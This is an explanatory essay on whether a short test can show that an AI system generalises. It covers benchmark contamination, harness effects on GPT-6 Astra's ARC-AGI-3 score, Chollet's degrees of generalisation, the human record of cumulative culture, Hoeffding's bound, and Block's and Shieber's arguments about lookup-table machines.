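# Can a short test show that an AI system generalises?

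## What a test of generalisation has to show

An AI system generalises when it performs correctly on cases that differ from those in its training. Generalisation comes in degrees, from recognising one more photograph of a cat to learning a trade that did not exist a generation ago. Researchers test for it mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They use benchmarks to compare systems, and a benchmark usually runs in hours. A model can score near the top of a hard benchmark while experts still disagree about whether it generalises.

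OpenAI began releasing the language model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that come without instructions. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day date the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3, called the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but not AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It noted that the games, unlike the world outside them, have deterministic rules and closed goals. Live Science also reported figures from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which found Astra level with its predecessor on a general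 index and worse than it at customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

The mismatch existed before Astra and has persisted since. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company SSI, described it to Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said a model can do very well on hard evaluations, yet when a programmer asks it to fix a bug, it introduces a second one, and when the programmer complains about the second, it brings back the first. He concluded that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". A year later the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and found that it could solve extremely hard problems but was bad at working out what its user wanted. Both accounts are the impressions of experienced observers.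 Part of the trouble is that one side of the dispute relies mostly on anecdotes like these, while the other has measurements.

### What goes into a score

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt describes the basic recipe for a benchmark: split the data into a training set and a test set, let model builders do whatever they like with the training set, and rank their models on the test set. Training data is the material from which a model learns, such as labelled photographs for a program that sorts cats from dogs, or a large share of the public web for a language model. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides the test side into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In the benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems with short answers, and the metric is an exact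 match with the right answer. The score comes from the task and the metric, but people then discuss it in terms of the phenomenon.

Hardt's split is easy to enforce when the training set is a fixed set of photographs, but much harder when it is most of the web, so testers rely on dates instead. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which nothing entered its training data. If the cutoff is 31 December 2025, an examination that teachers wrote in March 2026 cannot be in the training data. The 2025 examination can be, perhaps with worked solutions that someone posted on a forum, and the model may then reproduce a solution it could not have worked out itself. The presence of test items, or close copies of them, in the training data is called contamination.

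A test can also differ from training on purpose. Distribution shift is a difference between the kinds of cases in training and the kinds in the test or in use. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, describes an example from November 2026, in which Artificial Analysis gave nine language models control of a simulated humanoid robot. Each model had five practice runs per task, and for the scored runs the testers changed the room layouts and the lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, completing 61 of its 100 attempts and earning full marks on a toy piano, but no model got any laundry into the washing machine. The shift may not explain that failure, because the persistent problem was grasping, which was presumably just as hard in the practice rooms, and all nine models earned full marks for navigating a warehouse. To measure how much a shift lowers scores, a tester needs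 to compare scores from the practised rooms with scores from the changed rooms.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. If a reasoning benchmark accepts answers only in a strict computer-readable format, a model that reasons correctly but misplaces a bracket scores zero, even though the error was in formatting. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed use structured formats of this kind. Only 53.4% of the articles introducing those benchmarks offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. The articles date from 2018 to 2024, so newer benchmarks may do better.

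The last ingredient, which headlines usually omit, is the harness, the software around a model that controls its prompts, memory, tools and limits on attempts. ARC Prize tested Astra in two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model and lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* noted that Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. Many outlets, including TNW, had compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is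 still an enormous jump.

### How far is far enough?

None of these terms specifies how different a case has to be before success on it is good evidence of generalisation. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), which introduced the first ARC test, sorts generalisation into four degrees according to what is unknown before the test.

The lowest degree on Chollet's scale is no generalisation at all. A program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible position never meets any uncertainty, so on his account it has nothing to generalise to, even if it plays perfectly. Local generalisation covers new examples of a familiar task, as when a classifier trained on many labelled photographs of cats and dogs sorts photographs it has not processed before. Broad generalisation covers a whole category of tasks and environments, including situations that the system's makers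 could not foresee. Chollet's example is a household robot that can enter a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything earlier. His example is humans, and flying aircraft is a fair illustration, since nothing in human evolution involved it. In 2019 Chollet thought that arguably no AI system had reached even the broad degree. The dispute over Astra is partly about whether that is still true.

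Chollet also distinguishes between cases that are new only to the system and cases that are new to its developer as well, which matters for test design. He calls success on cases new only to the system system-centric generalisation, since the developer may have met many similar cases and built the solution in. Developer-aware generalisation requires success on cases that are new to both. An engineer who studies a thousand puzzles of one type and writes rules for solving them will produce a program that does well on puzzle 1,001, mostly because of the engineer's work.

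*Does "generalization" generalize?*, Shashwat Goel's blog post about what to evaluate in 2026, argues that generalisation is a continuous spectrum and shouldn't be divided into "in distribution" and "out of distribution". That division made sense when a training set was a well-defined sample. But a current language model will correctly answer a question with completely novel phrasing, or with a misspelling nobody has produced before, so nearly everything it handles is literally new. Goel instead asks how far a system can correctly extrapolate from what it has already seen. Its success depends on that distance and on how hard the developer optimised the model for nearby cases. He applies the same reasoning to people, who cope extremely well with changes in their physical surroundings, where evolution had a long time to work, but much less easily with novel mathematics.

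Chollet's view is closer to Goel's than it looks, because he also describes a spectrum, with his four degrees as points along it. If generalisation is a matter of distance, as in Goel's version, then one score on one set of tasks shows performance at only one distance. A better test would show how performance falls as the tasks move away from the training data. There is no agreed way to measure that distance, and measuring it is especially hard for testers outside a company that does not publish its training data. Chollet's coarse degrees are easier to use, because a tester can at least find out whether a type of task was public before the model was built.

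### The unit test as a pattern

A short test of generalisation, meaning one that people can run on a finished model in days, might look something like a software engineer's unit test, which checks one small part of a program. For example, a unit test for a function that returns the number of days in a month might call the function with February 2024 and compare the answer with 29. The test runs in a fraction of a second, gives the same result each time, and either passes or fails. Programmers keep hundreds of these tests and run them after every change.

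The idea has two problems when applied to language models, and the first is that their answers aren't reliably repeatable. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, describes a chatbot that receives the same simple arithmetic question a hundred times under identical conditions and answers it correctly most of the time. Google DeepMind built a benchmark, Humanity's First Exam, around the gap between usually and always being right, and the leading model scored 92.4%. A single pass is therefore weaker evidence than it is in software, so the tester has to repeat items and report a pass rate.

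The other, worse problem is that a function containing only the instruction to return 29 also passes the February test. In ordinary programming this hardly matters, because the programmer wants the function to work and anyone can read the code. Nobody can read a large language model that way, and its developer has strong commercial reasons to want it to pass. A short test therefore has to be designed so that a system can't pass by returning stored answers. Five requirements follow, and they overlap with the principles that Chollet borrowed from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities. Those principles call for batteries of tasks unknown to both the system and its developer, with explicit standards of reliability and validity.

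The tasks must be new to the model. At a minimum, this means no contamination. A test of more than local generalisation must meet Chollet's stronger condition that the developer could not have prepared for that type of task.

The tasks in a test must measure the ability the test is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out a standard way to check this. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others (convergent validity). Scores on these benchmarks should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity). Otherwise, the correlation between the mathematics benchmarks could come from anything that improves all scores at once, such as skill at following instructions.

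The test must run in days because new models are released so quickly. GPT-6 Astra appeared in early September 2026, and reviewers were already judging GPT-6.2 Astra in November. By the end of a two-year test, hardly anyone would still be using the model tested. Cost also limits the test's design. ARC Prize reported costs of between about $17,000 and $50,000 for each setting in which it ran Astra, so repeating every item many times would be expensive.

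The result must separate general systems from narrow ones. Chollet gives the example of OpenAI Five, a system that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could only play a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters out of more than 100, and within days of the public being able to play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. A narrow system had passed what looked like a demanding test. One safeguard is to try any proposed test on a deliberately specialised program. If that program passes, passing the test is not evidence of generality.

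Finally, the test must be hard to train for. Writing new questions every month doesn't ensure this, because, as Goel argues, a developer needs only a description of the kind of question to produce training data that resembles it. Sutskever told Patel how this can happen without anyone intending to cheat. Companies have teams that build practice environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and training strengthens whatever earned a good grade. Those teams take inspiration from the evaluations they want the next release to do well on. The incentive is strong because, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the case for a new machine-learning algorithm rests largely on beating the best existing score.

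There is real disagreement about how much fresh questions help. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, with top scores bunched near the maximum. They recommend refreshing questions monthly, generating questions at the moment of testing, and keeping held-out sets under strict access control. Goel thinks that even such "live" benchmarks are finished unless the kind of task also keeps changing unpredictably. He seems to be right about fresh questions of a familiar kind, which deal with contamination but still allow practice on the format. His argument applies less easily to secret sets of an undisclosed kind, at least until developers work out what is in them.

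Re-running an evaluation under different conditions until the score improves can also inflate the result, without any training. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford, quoted by TNW, call this "benchmaxxing", a word Goel uses for training towards the test. Fixing the harness and the number of runs before the test begins is an effective remedy.

### A mathematics set against the five requirements

A model might answer 95 out of 100 past problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. Benchmark makers like these problems because each answer is a whole number, which a machine can easily mark.

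A set of past AIME problems is easily quick enough, since it runs in hours. Anyone can repeat the test, and each answer is either right or wrong. But it does badly on novelty, because past exams and their solutions are widely available online. An exam written after the model's knowledge cutoff would avoid this contamination, but the AIME has had much the same style for decades, so the developer would still have known what kind of problems to expect.

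The link to ability holds in part. Solving these problems takes mathematical reasoning, and the case would be stronger if the model also did well on other mathematics sets. But Bean and colleagues point out that the examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, since students have no calculators, so a high score would not predict performance on the same problems with larger numbers. A tester can check this in an afternoon by changing the numbers.

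The set does not distinguish general systems from narrow ones, and Sutskever's example of two students shows why. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, works through every problem and memorises every technique. The other practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Sutskever and Patel both expect the second to have the better career, but an employer could not tell from the contest results alone which student was which. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, but more extreme, because developers collect every available problem and then generate variations to train on as well. Developers can do the same with AIME problems, so the set is not resistant to training.

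The 95% score therefore supports a claim only about AIME-style problems with convenient numbers, tested under one harness. In Chollet's terms that is local generalisation, and it may be less if the past papers were in the training data.

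## Why people are judged general: the record of many generations

A high mark on past AIME papers would be narrow evidence about a student, too. The usual reason for thinking that people have general intelligence is their record over many generations, which has little to do with exams. Within about twelve thousand years, people went from hunting and gathering to farming, built cities, invented writing and eventually worked out quantum mechanics. This is cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and technique that each generation inherits, improves and passes on. Children born at any point in that period could also learn what their society knew by then, and some added to it. That ability is called cross-generational participation, and the argument for general intelligence depends on it as much as on the inventions.

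### The argument in steps

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human brains changed little while farming, science and computing appeared.
2. Evolution did not select anyone for skill at these tasks, which did not exist when the human brain took its present form.
3. People born into any society or generation can learn its knowledge and tools, and some of them add to it.
4. The capacity behind all this is therefore not tied to particular tasks.

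The conclusion that people are general is an inference to the best explanation, so it could be false even if the premises are true. The main rival explanation is that people have many separate instincts, one for each thing they do well. But instincts take many generations to evolve, and there was no time to evolve one for programming. Another is that a few exceptional people did everything, which doesn't fit with millions of ordinary people learning to program.

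The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) gives a version of this argument in *Foom & Doom 1*. He notes that a single brain design produced agriculture, science, computers and rockets, although none of these has much to do with life on the African savannah. For example, he points out that an ordinary person can work out the controls of a new kind of remote-controlled robot and improve within a few hours, without any biological change to the species. Byrnes goes further than the four steps above, since he thinks the human cortex runs one fairly simple learning algorithm that AI researchers have yet to discover. The argument from the record doesn't depend on that claim.

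An online reference article, *general intelligence*, makes the same case by comparing species. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a human can look at both and imagine an enormous dam with a honeycomb structure inside. Humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains only about three times as large, yet they learn a far wider range of subjects. Cantlon (2024), reviewing what separates humans from other primates, adds that most of the distinctive behaviours, including mathematics, logical reasoning and technology, have to be learned. Each presumably also relies on some inborn machinery.

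### Did human brains stay the same?

Recent genetics has made the simplest version of the premise about brains hard to defend. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari et al., 2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in West Eurasia, roughly Europe and the Middle East, over 18,000 years. The researchers looked for directional selection, in which a gene variant keeps becoming more common because its carriers leave more descendants. Migration can also make a variant more common, so they tested whether steady selection in one direction, at all times and places, explained a variant's frequencies better than population structure alone. They found that strong selection had affected many hundreds of variants in the last 10,000 years.

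Some of these changes may involve the brain. A polygenic score adds up the small statistical effects of many variants on one trait. Akbari and colleagues found that some scores had shifted by about one standard deviation, measured against variation among people today, and that scores for cognitive performance had risen. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* describes a similar rise in a score for general cognition among 3,244 ancient West Eurasians, but a separate score for variants in parts of the genome linked to language stayed flat over more than 18,000 years.

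Evolution evidently continued after culture took off, but it's doubtful that these changes explain the technology. Nobody knows what the scores meant in the past. Researchers derive them from people in industrialised societies, and *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans* warns that genetic studies of intelligence measure performance against a Western education system. A variant that helps someone stay in school today may have spread in the Bronze Age because it protected people from an infection. Dutchen (2026), summarising the Akbari results for Harvard in *Massive Ancient-DNA Study Reveals Natural Selection Has Accelerated in Recent Human Evolution*, writes that it isn't yet clear what made each gene advantageous in prehistory. Scores can also differ between populations without any selection. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient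 Eurasians* links the height difference between northern and southern Europe to differing amounts of Steppe ancestry rather than to selection for height. The Akbari method tries to exclude such effects, so this is more a reason for caution about these scores in general than a criticism of that paper.

The timing doesn't fit well either. *Evolutionary Trajectories* found that scores related to cognition stagnated or fell slightly between the Early Upper Palaeolithic, more than 30,000 years ago, and the Neolithic, when farming reached Europe, so on that evidence no rise came before farming. For later inventions, a rough calculation shows how small any change would be. A score that rises steadily by one standard deviation in 10,000 years would rise by 0.04 standard deviations in the four centuries since Galileo, and by less than 0.01 in the eighty or so years since the first electronic computers.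 A change that small could not give a species the ability to program if it didn't already have it.

The data also come only from West Eurasia. A genetic change there can't explain why people in China, Mexico and New Guinea began farming independently, or why people with ancestors from all over the world now do physics and write software.

The premise should therefore be that human brains changed too little and too slowly to explain science and computing. This is enough for the argument, but it makes farming a weaker example, because ten thousand years is long enough for selection to have some effect.

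Farming is also a weak example for the premise about selection, because it extended skills that hunter-gatherers had long practised, such as encouraging useful plants and burning land to attract game. Reading is a better example. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and until recent centuries most people never learned to read, yet today nearly every child can. *Multivariate genome-wide association analysis of dyslexia and quantitative reading skill* tested 104 variants associated with dyslexia for signs of selection over the past 15,000 years. It found no overall trend, although 13 individual variants did show one, perhaps because they affect other traits. This result can't rule out weak selection, but it is what one would expect if children read with abilities that evolved for something else.

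### Why the record is good evidence

The author of a school examination chooses the questions and knows the answers. The problems in the human record came from droughts, diseases, long distances and the behaviour of metals, so nobody could have designed them to suit human minds. People did choose which problems to work on, and probably preferred ones that looked solvable, but nobody decided in advance that people should be able to both smelt copper and prove theorems about prime numbers.

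Nobody had the answers in advance, either, so contamination was impossible. For technology, the usual way to check an answer is to see whether it works. Pothos and Widdows (2025) describe in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* how the printing press made it much easier to share accurate tables of astronomical sightings, which, together with the compass and the sextant, allowed more accurate long-distance navigation. A sailor who relied on inaccurate tables would have missed the port, even if the astronomer was well regarded.

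The same example shows why successes that support later successes are better evidence than separate ones. A model with a 90% chance of getting each benchmark question right will score about 90%, and its mistakes on some questions don't affect the others. But if ten steps each have a 90% chance of being right and each depends on the one before, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35%. With fifty steps, it's about 0.5%. Modern technology depends on far longer chains, so people must either have been extremely accurate at each step or have been good at finding and fixing mistakes. History suggests that they mostly fixed mistakes. Alchemists, for example, were wrong about a great deal for centuries before chemists corrected their errors.

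This makes the record very strong evidence that something is general. It is less clear whether that something is a person.

### Does the credit belong to culture?

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* that people owe their success mainly to culture and much less to individual cleverness. He calls this the collective brain. A society solves problems by pooling and passing on the discoveries of many people, most of whom could not have made the others' discoveries themselves. European explorers stranded in unfamiliar country often died where local people lived comfortably, although both had the same kind of brain. Some isolated societies lost the ability to make complex things such as boats once their population became too small. Chimpanzees beat humans on some tests of working memory. A physics graduate would probably fail to make bronze from scratch without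 instructions.

The two sides draw opposite lessons from the Moon landing. People who credit the individual brain find it astonishing that an animal that evolved in Africa could work out how to walk on the Moon. People who credit culture point out that the Americans put Wernher von Braun in charge of developing the rocket because he had already built rockets for Nazi Germany. In their view, human problem-solving depends so heavily on relevant experience that even a superpower had to recruit someone from abroad who had it.

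Pothos and Widdows also stress that human achievement depends on communities of knowledge, which language, especially written language, made possible. They find no evidence that any other animal does science, but they think humans differ from other animals mostly in outcomes. They conclude that, apart from complex language, human intelligence does not differ in kind from that of many animals. If they are right, the four-step argument is evidence about shared knowledge and language much more than about human brains.

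Cross-generational participation answers part of this objection, because it concerns what one learner can do in one lifetime. A newborn baby has inherited no technology. Twenty-five years later the same person may be designing microchips, or, if born on a Polynesian island a thousand years ago, learning to navigate by the stars. Culture supplies the knowledge in both cases, but the same kind of learner has to be able to take in two very different bodies of it. The stranded explorers also support this reply, because those who had the chance to learn from the people living there could survive, even though they had arrived without local knowledge.

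The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan is an extreme case of what a single learner can do. He grew up poor in a small Indian town and, according to *The Parable Of The Talents*, taught himself from books borrowed from local college students. He solved the problems in them until only unsolved ones remained, then began inventing ways to solve those. He used books from the collective brain to produce mathematics that it did not yet contain. Ramanujan was a genius, and most people who learn mathematics add nothing to it, but the premise requires only that almost anyone can learn a good deal and that some people contribute.

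People can learn alphabets and textbooks probably because societies adapt them to learners. Teachers drop explanations that confuse children, and a writing system that nobody could learn would die out. This explanation is less convincing for quantum mechanics, because a textbook writer can simplify the explanation but can't change the physics.

Byrnes observes that humans built their culture without anyone outside to assign the tasks or keep the project on track. He adds that children who grow up without exposure to any grammatical language will create one together, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with Nicaraguan Sign Language. His critics answer that no brilliant person has ever grown up without other people to imitate, and that the first human language probably took centuries or millennia to develop. Both points seem right. People can build culture from very little, but they do it in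 groups, and usually slowly.

Despite this objection, the record is still good evidence that an individual human can learn almost any field that other humans have developed, though it's poor evidence that an individual could invent much alone. A language model also inherits a culture, through its training data. If someone had somehow trained a large model in 1950, without the internet, it might not have been able to do much. Inheriting knowledge therefore shouldn't count against a model, any more than it counts against Ramanujan. A model's generality depends on whether it can also learn what it did not inherit, and add to it.

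### One species and one history

The comparison with chimpanzees has a statistical weakness, because only one species has landed probes on Mars or proved Fermat's Last Theorem. *general intelligence* treats the fact that these two abilities go together across species as a strong hint that they share a cause. But every trait that distinguishes humans from chimpanzees, including hairlessness, also goes together with landing probes on Mars. Luck may also have played a large part in human achievements. Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, and nobody farmed for more than nine-tenths of that time. Perhaps a change of climate set off a chain of events that could have happened to some other animal with hands and a social life.

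A single history contains many trials. People invented farming several times in places that had no contact with each other, and people in Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica each invented writing, which is hard to explain by a single stroke of luck. Each of the billions of children who have lived is a further trial of the ability to learn. People have also succeeded in fields as varied as sailing, surgery and algebra. Each success could have a separate cause, but a shared cause is simpler. Even early humans depended on cooking, grinding and other ways of preparing food that each generation had to teach the next, so later successes don't seem to have come from a sudden change of luck.

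The reply works for conclusions about humans but doesn't help much with other kinds of mind, because the learner in all of these trials was human. In people, the ability to learn many subjects comes with common sense, physical skill and a talent for dealing with other people, so seeing one is good reason to expect the rest. *general intelligence* itself cautions that breadth of learning and human levels of performance might not occur together in a mind with a different design. An AI system could presumably contribute to mathematics for years and still be unable to run a shop.

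### Are people general at all?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, reject this conclusion and argue that people are specialists who can't see their own limits. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever. He is good at chess by human standards, but an ordinary computer can run a program that plays far better, and writing such a program is no longer very difficult. They conclude that humans are bad at chess but have only each other for comparison. They also mention echolocation, which many animals can do but humans cannot do at a high level. In their view, people adapt extremely well, but only within the range of tasks that evolution made important.

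Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They claimed that the human brain is general in the same way as a Turing machine, an idealised computer, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues replied that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

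That reply succeeds against the Turing-machine argument. It does much less to weaken the argument from the record, which doesn't depend on people being able to solve every possible problem. No physical system can. *general intelligence* gives the example of a cryptographic hash, a scrambled version of a text that is easy to compute and may be impossible to reverse. A trivial program that has the original text stored in it can "solve" this problem, and a superintelligence might not be able to. Humans can be far from the top of the scale of generalisation and still be far above everything else on it, so their limits don't make the difference in breadth between them and chimpanzees unremarkable. Chollet likewise calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues quote him and regard that phrase as a contradiction, but this is largely a disagreement about the word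 "general".

Their factual claim that people adapt only within the range of tasks that mattered in evolution is harder to reconcile with the record. People developed special relativity, which was of no use to their ancestors on the savannah. Chess programs are also an awkward example for the claim, because people who could not play at that level wrote them. A species that routinely overcomes its limits this way is more general than a test of its unaided members would suggest. Goldfeder and colleagues could answer that physics and programming reuse evolved abilities such as spatial reasoning and planning. That is very likely true, but if those abilities are enough to develop relativity, the range of tasks they cover is not narrow.

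Their objection holds only as a warning about sampling. People notice the problems they solved, but problems that no human could even formulate left no trace, so we can't use the record to estimate what proportion of all problems humans can handle. It only supports the comparative claim that humans have mastered far more fields than any other animal, including many that evolution did not prepare them for.

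Both sides also agree on more than the title suggests. Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim not for generality but for adaptability, which includes how quickly a system learns a new task and how many tasks it can learn. The premise about newcomers describes the same ability in people.

### The trouble with hindsight

An observer judging 50,000 years ago whether humans had general intelligence would have found small groups of people with fire, stone tools and well-prepared food, but no sign of mathematics. If the premise about brains is even roughly right, those people already had most of the capacity that later produced physics. Judging them by their accumulated technology would have led to the wrong conclusion, then and for tens of thousands of years afterwards. The lack of a record is therefore very weak evidence that the capacity is missing, in a new AI system as much as in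 early humans.

The lateness of this evidence doesn't weaken the conclusion about people, but it does mean that nobody can use accumulated technology to test something new. Participation can serve as a test because an observer can watch it happen. The visitor could have taught a child from one of those groups to count or read, and would have had an answer within a few years.

Even a few years is too long to wait when judging a language model. One proposed shortcut, the Einstein test, is to train a model only on old texts and check whether it can make a discovery that people made later. Testers already have the benefit of hindsight about that discovery, so they don't have to wait.

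### What a short test would have to keep

The length of the record is not what makes it convincing. Twelve thousand years of people solving the same kind of puzzle would show little. A short test can therefore give up the length, provided that it keeps these properties:

- The problems come from somewhere other than the developer, and nobody has picked them to suit the system.
- Neither the system nor its developer has the answers beforehand, but something outside both of them, such as a working device or a proof checker, can settle whether an answer is right.
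- Later tasks depend on earlier results, so that an undetected mistake causes trouble further on.
- The system starts without the relevant knowledge and learns it from the kind of material a human newcomer would get.
- The same system copes with several unrelated fields, and nobody rebuilds or retrains it in between.
- The system adds something that another learner, human or machine, can pick up and use.

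Several of these conflict with each other in a test that lasts only days. Problems with unknown answers are the hardest to mark. A long chain of dependent tasks takes time that the tester also needs to cover a range of fields. Any deliberate test has an examiner who chooses the problems, so the best a tester can do is draw them from events or discoveries that the tester doesn't control. Even a week-long test can include passing knowledge between generations if the tester replaces the members of a group one at a time, as researchers do when they study cumulative culture in the laboratory.

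The collective-brain objection means that a tester must first decide whether to test one model or a group. A single model with no reference material is like a stranded explorer, while a thousand copies with a shared library are closer to a society. Either may be worth testing, but the group's result doesn't show what one copy can do, and a single model may fail only because it was given nothing to learn from.

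## What a finite set of answers can prove

A test of one model or a group of models contains a limited number of tasks, and the interesting claim is about tasks that aren't in it. Statistics can justify part of the inference from tested to untested tasks precisely and with little effort, but only under conditions that most benchmarks don't meet.

### Sampling from a fixed population

Suppose a tester has a program that can generate ten million different arithmetic word problems, all with numbers below 100. A finished model would answer some fraction of the ten million correctly, which is its true score. Running them all would be expensive, so the tester draws 1,000 at random, and the model gets 950 right. The true score is probably near 95%, and an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far away it can plausibly be:

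P(|observed − true| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Here n is the number of problems and ε is the margin of error. The left side is the probability that the observed score differs from the true score by ε or more. For 95% confidence, the tester sets the right side to 0.05, which gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). With 1,000 problems the margin is 0.043, or about 4.3 percentage points, so the true score should lie between 90.7% and 99.3%. With 100 problems the margin is 13.6 points, and with 10,000 it is 1.4. The size of the population doesn't appear in the formula, so 1,000 problems would give the same margin for a population of ten billion.

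The bound is cautious because it has to hold for every possible true score. For a score near 95%, a standard confidence interval would extend only about 1.4 points either way.

The proof shows where each condition matters. If p is the true score, each answer earns 1 or 0, and p on average. For any positive number s, the chance that the total exceeds its expected value np by at least nε is at most e^(−snε) times the average value of e^(s(total − np)). If the draws are independent, that average splits into n separate factors, each at most e^(s²/8) because an answer can't earn less than 0 or more than 1. The chance is therefore at most e^(ns²/8 − snε), which is smallest when s = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). The same argument covers totals that are too low, which is why the full bound has a 2 in front.

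If twenty problems share one passage of text, the factors in the proof no longer separate, and the real margin is usually wider. If the tester picks problems by hand, p is no longer the average result of a draw. The proof also assumes that the model was finished before the draw. If a developer runs 200 finished versions on the same 1,000 problems and reports the best, multiplying the right side of the inequality by 200 corrects for the selection and widens the margin to 6.7 points, but there is no useful correction for contamination.

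Even when every condition holds, the bound doesn't cover problems outside the population. As with the AIME problems, a high score with small numbers may not carry over to larger ones. If half of the problems a user cares about have seven-digit numbers, the model's score on them all could be anywhere from 45% to almost 100%. Knowing that the model scores exactly 95% on the small numbers would only narrow that range to 47.5%–97.5%.

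A tester can't fix this by making the population "all tasks", because nobody has a list of all tasks or an agreed way to decide how likely each should be in a random draw.

### A machine that has stored every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would do well on an entire population of questions without having any intelligence. He was criticising the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person for a fixed time, such as an hour, and tries to tell which is which.

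A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible one-hour typed conversations is finite, though enormous. Block imagines a team of programmers who list every conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. To keep the personality consistent, they write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha might give. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge responds, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark it makes.

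A longer test doesn't solve the problem in principle, since the programmers could prepare a bigger table for any fixed length. Questions about the news don't either, because the machine could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for 25 years. Block extends the argument to robots. A robot whose eyes have limited resolution can receive only a finite number of different inputs in a given time, so programmers could in principle store a response to each of them. So for any behavioural test with a time limit, some table would pass it.

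He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. In his best example, which involves no computer, Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly, but only because he copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber points out in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006) that Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched the stored-reply objection in 1956.

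The function that always returns 29 is a tiny table of this kind. Random sampling exposes it quickly because the function gives the wrong answer for most other months. But sampling can't expose the Aunt Bertha machine, which has a stored reply for every question the judge could have drawn.

### The table would not fit in the universe

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that Block's machine is logically possible but argues that nobody could build it. He borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science, where one party convinces another that a claim is true by answering random questions.

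For example, Peter claims that two huge networks have different structures, meaning that no relabelling of the points would turn one into the other. Victoria can't check this herself, so she secretly picks one of the networks at random, shuffles its labels and asks Peter which one it was. If the structures differ, he can work out the answer, given enough computing power. If they are the same, the shuffled copy could have come from either network, and he has to guess. Victoria repeats the test 20 times, making a new random choice each time. If Peter were guessing, his chance of getting every answer right would be about one in a million. Victoria doesn't have a proof in the ordinary sense, but she knows how small the risk of error is.

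Shieber treats the Turing test in a similar way, although he offers this as an analogy and not as a formal result. If a judge draws k questions at random from the whole space of possible questions, a system that can handle less than half of that space has a chance of at most e^(−k/16) of getting more than 75% of them right. That is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. (For 300 questions Shieber gives 1 in 10^10, but his formula gives only about 1 in 140 million. Hoeffding's bound is tighter here, at e^(−k/8), and gives smaller odds than either figure.)

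Answers to only the questions the judge asks take up little room. But to handle half of all possible conversations, a system that relies on stored replies must store replies for about half of them, and the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length. Shieber estimates from physics, rounding up generously, that the observable universe can hold at most 10^200 bits. The number of possible English conversations exceeds that at about 670 characters, or 140 words, which takes less than a minute to speak. If his estimate were too low by a thousand orders of magnitude, the test would need about 800 words, or four minutes.

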